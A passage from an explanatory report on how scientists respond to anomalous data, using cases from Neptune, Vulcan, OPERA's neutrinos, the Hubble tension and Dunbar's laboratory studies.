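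Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, gave the best-known account of how scientists respond to anomalies in 1962. *The structure of scientific revolutions* (Kuhn, 1996) describes most research as *normal science*, in which scientists solve puzzles using a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions, their *paradigm*. When a prediction fails, colleagues first suspect the scientist rather than the paradigm. An *anomaly* is a puzzle that scientists repeatedly fail to solve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a *crisis* begins when scientists lose confidence that the paradigm can solve its most worrying anomalies, and a revolution follows if a rival paradigm replaces it. Kuhn adds that scientists don't give up a paradigm until they have another, and that their patience can be justified. For sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory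 gave only half the observed motion of the Moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the Earth. Some people proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that only the mathematics had been wrong.

In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos divided a research programme into a *hard core* of assumptions that its members agree not to question and a *protective belt* of assumptions that they may adjust. When a prediction fails, they change the belt. They may reinterpret the observation, for example by blaming a telescope, or accommodate it by adding an unseen body. Paradigm change replaces the core. To guard against endless excuses, Lakatos called a programme *progressive* if its adjustments make new predictions and observers confirm some of them, and *degenerating* if the adjustments only patch up known failures.

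Newton's laws were the core in two of the cases below, and Einstein's theory of relativity in the other.

| Anomaly | Size | Accepted explanation | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit of Uranus | About 2 arcminutes by 1845 | A new planet (accommodation) | 25 years |
| Orbit of Mercury | 43 arcseconds per century | A new theory of gravity (paradigm change) | 56 years |
| Early neutrinos | 60.7 billionths of a second | Faulty equipment (reinterpretation) | 5 months |

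### Neptune and Vulcan

After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, astronomers found that earlier observers had recorded it as a star, as far back as 1690. In 1821, Alexis Bouvard tried to calculate its orbit but couldn't fit both the old and the recent observations, so he discarded the old ones as inaccurate. This reinterpretation soon failed because Uranus drifted from his predicted positions. It was about half an arcminute off in 1832 and two arcminutes off by 1845, which is about a fifteenth of the full Moon's width. To explain the discrepancy, astronomers considered a comet's impact, a fluid in space that slowed the planet down, an unseen moon, a law of gravity that changed at great distances, and an undiscovered planet.

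Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge each calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain the irregularities in Uranus's orbit. Johann Galle in Berlin received a letter from Le Verrier on 23 September 1846 and found Neptune that night, within a degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted. Le Verrier was partly lucky. He put Neptune at about 36 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, when it is actually at 30, but his predicted orbit was close to the real one in the decades around the discovery.

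In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, was moving around the Sun faster than Newton's theory predicted. The pull of the other planets explained about 530 arcseconds (3,600ths of a degree) per century, which left 38 unexplained. Simon Newcomb raised the unexplained figure to 43 in 1882. Le Verrier could have removed the excess by assuming that Venus was at least a tenth heavier, but that would have made the predictions for the Earth's motion wrong. He instead proposed a planet, or a group of smaller bodies, between Mercury and the Sun.

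That year a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier believed him, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Le Verrier estimated that it had about a seventeenth of Mercury's mass, far too little to explain the whole excess. He predicted that it would cross the Sun in March 1877, but nobody saw it. During an eclipse in 1878, two astronomers reported unknown objects near the Sun, but others could not confirm the sightings. Photographs of three eclipses between 1901 and 1908 showed no body of the necessary size. Others had suggested that rings of dust might explain the excess. In 1894 Asaph Hall tried changing the law of gravity. Gravity weakens with the square of distance, and he showed that raising the exponent from 2 to 2.00000016 would fit Mercury's motion. The Moon's motion later ruled this out.

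Albert Einstein solved the problem in November 1915 with general relativity. His theory adds a small advance to the perihelion on each orbit:

$$\Delta\varphi=\frac{6\pi GM}{c^{2}a(1-e^{2})}$$

Here *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, *a* half the orbit's longest diameter and *e* a measure of how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury, the formula gives about 0.104 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 per century. Hall had chosen his exponent to produce the right answer, whereas Einstein's formula contains nothing that he could have adjusted. A match is therefore much stronger evidence for Einstein's theory than for Hall's, for the same reason that Bayes' rule penalises flexible models.

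Le Verrier had good reason to propose an unseen planet in 1859, since doing so had worked in 1846. The size of the discrepancy didn't show which case needed a new theory. Mercury's anomaly was the smaller one, needing about 280 years to build up an excess of two arcminutes, but it was the one that required a new theory. Lakatos's test separates the two cases because astronomers found Neptune where the calculations put it and never found Vulcan. But the test doesn't specify how long to wait for a prediction to be confirmed. By 1870 astronomers had been looking for Vulcan for eleven years, less than half the twenty-five years that the problem of Uranus had taken.

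Mercury's orbit also fits poorly with the idea that anomalies drive revolutions. Kuhn observes that nobody seriously questioned Newton's theory because of it, and that the anomaly did not help create the crisis that led to relativity. Einstein was trying to reconcile gravity with his earlier theory of space and time. Unlike Ortoleva's agent, most astronomers kept a model they knew was slightly wrong until somebody working on a different problem produced a better one.

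### The neutrinos that seemed to beat light

In September 2011 the OPERA physics collaboration announced that neutrinos, particles with almost no mass, had travelled faster than light. The neutrinos had travelled 730 kilometres through the Earth from CERN, near Geneva, to a detector under Gran Sasso in Italy. They appeared to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) before light would have, a lead of about 18 metres. This lead was six times the standard deviation, the typical size of the error the physicists expected. If errors follow a bell curve, an error at least that large would occur by chance about twice in a billion measurements.

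When the OPERA physicists reported neutrinos travelling faster than light, they had spent months looking for a mistake, and they offered no theory to explain the result. Others soon proposed explanations, including shortcuts through extra dimensions. Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow argued that the result was an error. They calculated that neutrinos travelling that fast would lose most of their energy on the way, and ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, found no such loss. Neutrinos from an exploding star had also reached the Earth within hours of its light in 1987. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light. But those neutrinos had much less energy, so a defender of the result could argue that only high-energy neutrinos travel faster than light.

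OPERA repeated the measurement that autumn with much shorter pulses, to rule out errors in the neutrinos' departure times. Twenty neutrinos arrived about 62 nanoseconds early. But the repeat used the same timing equipment, and in February 2012 the collaboration reported two faults in it. A badly connected optical fibre had made the neutrinos look about 73 nanoseconds early, and a clock running slightly fast had made them look about 15 nanoseconds late. Together these accounted for nearly all of the lead. ICARUS timed the neutrinos with its own equipment and reported in March that it had found no lead, and by June all four detectors at Gran Sasso had given the same result.

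The urn example showed that repeating an observation under the same bad lamp proves little, and OPERA's repeated measurements likewise all relied on the same badly connected fibre. The figure of two in a billion was correct for the errors the physicists had allowed for, but it left out the chance of a loose connector, which is much greater in any large experiment.

### The Hubble constant in 2026

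Astronomers do not yet know how to resolve their disagreement over the *Hubble constant*, the rate at which the universe is expanding now. They can measure it by comparing how far away galaxies are with how fast they are receding. They find the distances with a *distance ladder*, which uses geometry for nearby galaxies, stars of known brightness for farther ones, and supernovae (exploding stars) for those farther still. They can also predict the constant from the cosmic microwave background, light released about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. The prediction assumes the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, in which the universe contains ordinary matter, slow-moving dark matter and a constant dark energy.

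*CosmoVerse Data Challenge* (Li, Di Valentino and colleagues, 2026) gives the Hubble constant as 73.50 ± 0.81 kilometres per second per megaparsec (about 3.3 million light years) from local distances and 67.19 ± 0.38 from the background light. The gap is 9 per cent, or about 7.1 standard deviations. A decade ago it was only two to three standard deviations, according to *The Hubble tension* (Cai and Wang, 2026), which also describes two earlier disputes. The first estimates, of around 500, implied a universe younger than the Earth, and for decades afterwards astronomers argued over whether the value was 50 or 100. Better distance measurements settled both disputes without a new theory, which is a reason to suspect an error this time too.

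For *The Local Distance Network* (Casertano, Anand and colleagues, 2025), a large group of specialists voted on which methods to rely on before calculating anything. Leaving out either of the two main kinds of star barely changed the result, and replacing the supernovae with other indicators changed it by less than 0.1. In *A network, not a single path*, a statement for the International Space Science Institute, the team concludes that a single overlooked error in local distances can't explain the Hubble tension. Several errors still could, and the methods share some foundations. *A Review on Resolving the Hubble Tension via Late-Universe Physics* (Jia, Dai and colleagues, 2026) notes that geometric distances to only four galaxies support the distance ladder.

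The best independent check, published in October 2026, is less conclusive. In *TDCOSMO 2026*, Birrer, Cappellari and colleagues used eleven quasars (very bright, distant galactic centres) whose light reaches us by several paths because a galaxy in between bends it. The delays between the images give distances without the ladder. The researchers hid the result from themselves until they had finished the analysis. They got 71.1, with an uncertainty of about 2.4, which is one standard deviation below the local value and less than two above the prediction. When they combined this with other methods that avoid the ladder, the disagreement with the background light was 2.7 standard deviations, which is suggestive but much weaker than 7.1. They expect new telescope data to cut their uncertainty to 1.5 per cent. A result of 73.5 would then be more than five standard deviations from the prediction.

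Li, Di Valentino and colleagues show how much an analyst's choices can affect the result. They invited people to calculate the Hubble constant from public data on one kind of star, using shared software. The 26 submissions had a standard deviation of 7.38, which is larger than the gap between the two rival values. Many participants were trainees, so this spread doesn't measure the error in professional work, but professionals disagree too. One team gets 70.39 with this kind of star. Another gets 72.1 to 73.3 from all the available supernovae, and can closely reproduce the lower values by using only some of them.

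The proposed explanations fall under all three responses, although the last two are hard to place.

| Response | Proposal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | Errors in local distances | Several methods agree |
| Reinterpretation | Errors in measuring the background light | Three separate experiments agree |
| Reinterpretation | We live in an unusually empty region, so nearby galaxies recede faster | Known empty regions are too small and shallow |
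| Accommodation | An extra form of energy in the early universe | Predicts too much clustering of matter |
| Accommodation | Recent changes in dark energy or in the brightness of supernovae | Other distance measurements leave little room for them |
| Accommodation or paradigm change | Dark energy that interacts with dark matter | Has to alter several periods of cosmic history |
| Paradigm change | A different theory of gravity | No version has won general agreement |

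The extra energy in the early universe would work by shortening a ruler. Sound waves in the hot early universe left a pattern in the background light, whose angular size *θ* astronomers measure very precisely:

$$\theta=\frac{r}{D}$$

*r* is the distance the sound had travelled and *D* is the distance to the light's origin. A larger Hubble constant makes *D* smaller, so *r* must shrink to keep *θ* the same. If nothing else changes, raising the constant from 67.19 to 73.50 requires *r* to be 8.6 per cent shorter. Extra energy would have made the early universe expand faster and given the sound less time to travel. But refitting the rest of the model to the background light then tends to increase the predicted clustering of matter, which may already be too high.

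Whether interacting dark energy would be an accommodation or a paradigm change depends on which assumptions one counts as core. The proposal keeps general relativity and the expanding universe but gives up the constant dark energy that the Λ in ΛCDM stands for. In *Trouble with Hubble*, Smeenk (2022) argues that physicists who take ΛCDM seriously are obliged to resolve discrepancies by reanalysing measurements or adding complexity, which amounts to a commitment to reinterpretation or accommodation. He thinks the disagreement over the Hubble constant illustrates a benefit of taking the model seriously, but he also discusses how hard it is to argue that ΛCDM is permanent. Others have begun to use Kuhn's vocabulary. The physicist Dan Scolnic told Scientific American that the step up from "tension" is "crisis".

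Philosophers disagree about what it proves when different methods agree. Forgione (2025), in *The Disunity of Robustness*, finds that some accounts of when a result counts as robust favour errors as the explanation, while others favour new physics. Gueguen wants astronomers to search systematically for sources of error they haven't thought of, as well as reducing the known ones. The OPERA case supports her advice. The evidence so far counts heavily against one simple mistake in the local distances, but it doesn't favour any particular new theory.

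### What happens in working laboratories

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in leading molecular biology laboratories, recording the weekly meetings at which researchers presented their latest results. *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004) covers twelve of these meetings, from three laboratories. The researchers discussed 417 results, of which 223 (53 per cent) contradicted their predictions.

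They nearly always blamed the method first, for example a wrong incubation temperature. They then followed up 154 of the 223 results, using the same method, a modified one or similar control conditions, and 84 of the surprises occurred again. By then their explanations had changed:

| | Blamed the method | Gave a theoretical explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First time (223 results) | 196 (88%) | 27 (12%) |
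| After the surprise recurred (84 results) | 33 (39%) | 51 (61%) |

Fugelsang and colleagues treat the last column as revisions of theory. But they also say some of the first theoretical explanations used existing models, so the column may include reinterpretations.

The researchers said in interviews that they blamed the method because methods so often go wrong. Of the 154 surprises they followed up, 70 did not recur, another 33 still looked like faults in the method, and the remaining third received a theoretical explanation. An agent that expects two surprises in three to be errors is right to suspect an error first. But the researchers judged these cases themselves, and OPERA's short-pulse test shows that a follow-up can miss a fault. They may also have abandoned some real discoveries among the 69 surprises they didn't pursue.

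By contrast, Dunbar's earlier *How scientists think* found little attempt to explain unexpected findings away. In four meetings of one laboratory, 18 findings were unexpected, 22 were expected and 30 came from experiments without a prediction. Colleagues made 176 contributions to the discussion of the unexpected findings, against 23 for the expected ones, and 8 of the 10 that contradicted a hypothesis led to new hypotheses. However, Dunbar chose this laboratory because it had many unexpected findings, and he studied no others for this analysis. He also counted how much reasoning each finding received, whereas the later study classified the explanations, and a researcher can blame the method for a surprise but still take it seriously enough to repeat the experiment.

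Factors other than repetition also changed researchers' minds. Dunbar found that they ignored surprises that came early in a project and contradicted only a minor assumption, but paid attention if a surprise came late or contradicted a central assumption of the field. After one researcher drew eleven conclusions about HIV from his data, his colleagues in the laboratory narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of them. A blog post, *how real science labs work* (2014), quotes Dunbar's view that questions from colleagues are a powerful cause of conceptual change because they force the presenter to think about the research at a different level. The presenter must also believe that the surprise isn't an error. In the same post, Dunbar says that less experienced scientists were more willing to hold on to a hypothesis.

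Fugelsang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 32 paid volunteers, who judged whether a red pill caused happiness. Each volunteer completed six rounds, one for each pairing of a plausible, neutral or implausible theory of the effect with strong or weak evidence for it. In each round they read the theory and saw 40 patients, one at a time. At first the data influenced the volunteers' ratings less when the theory was implausible. After 40 patients this difference was no longer statistically significant, although with so few volunteers a small difference could have remained.

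Expecting errors can also hinder discovery. *How Scientists Reason* (Baker, 1994), a thesis that Dunbar supervised, describes an experiment by Michael Gorman in which people had to discover a hidden rule by testing examples. Gorman told some of them that the feedback might contain errors, although it never did. Even when he told them to try to disprove their ideas, they found the rule significantly less often, partly because they dismissed contrary evidence as error and partly because they spent time checking it.

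### Seven responses to anomalous data

The psychologists Clark Chinn and William Brewer made a more detailed list of responses in the early 1990s, after surveying historical and psychological research. Baker summarises their list, and the table adds to each item the closest of this report's three responses.

| Chinn and Brewer's response | What the scientist does | Closest response here |
|---|---|---|
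| Ignore | Shows no sign of noticing the data | None |
| Reject | Explains why the data are wrong | Reinterpretation |
| Exclude | Says the theory doesn't have to explain the data | None |
| Hold in abeyance | Expects the theory to explain the data one day | None |
| Reinterpret | Accepts the data and explains them with the existing theory | Reinterpretation |
| Peripheral change | Modifies one part of the theory | Accommodation |
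| Theory change | Gives up the theory | Paradigm change |

In these terms, Bouvard rejected the old sightings of Uranus, Le Verrier made a peripheral change to the list of planets, and Einstein changed the theory. Peripheral change corresponds only approximately to accommodation, because a scientist can also modify part of a theory without adding possibilities to it, for instance by correcting the mass of Venus.

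Three of the seven responses have no counterpart because the scientist doesn't explain the data at all. The most important of them is holding an anomaly in abeyance. Most astronomers did this with Mercury for half a century, with little harm because an error of 43 arcseconds per century spoiled few predictions. The formal theories have no good way to represent this response, though an agent with a catch-all comes closest. An agent that conditionalizes has to divide all its confidence among the explanations it has, whereas these astronomers kept using Newton's theory while admitting that they had no explanation.

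Chinn and Brewer also found that people's attachment to a theory affects how they respond to anomalies. They gave some students a lot of evidence that a meteor impact had killed the dinosaurs, and others much less. The first group was less likely to abandon the theory when they saw contrary evidence. Someone following Bayes' rule would also do this if the extra evidence was good, so the result doesn't show that the students were stubborn.

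### Which anomalies leave a record

Historians mostly study anomalies that led somewhere, which makes bold responses look more successful than they were. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 990 of 1,000 anomalies are errors and 10 reveal something new. If historians write about all ten discoveries but only two of the errors, 83 per cent of the recorded anomalies will have revealed something new, compared with 1 per cent of all anomalies. Vulcan and the OPERA neutrinos are errors that people still remember, the first because Einstein explained the orbit Vulcan was meant to account for, and the second because the result would have contradicted him. Lakatos made a similar point with an invented story about a physicist who explains a planet's wandering by an unseen planet, then a cloud of dust, then a magnetic field. If none of these is found, the episode is forgotten in old journals.

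Dunbar's method avoids part of this problem because he began recording before anyone knew which projects would succeed. Of the four projects he followed in one laboratory, two led to discoveries, one failed and one made little progress. But he chose laboratories run by scientists renowned for innovative work, all in one field and at one American university, so their researchers may be better than most at recognising which surprises matter. The 417 results also came from only 28 projects, so a few unusual projects could have shifted the percentages.

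His recordings also give a reason to distrust scientists' own accounts. Researchers often couldn't remember the steps that had led them to a new concept. They used 99 analogies in sixteen meetings but rarely recalled them in later interviews. Many of the analogies were also missing from their notebooks, so a historian relying on the notebooks wouldn't know that analogies had played any part.
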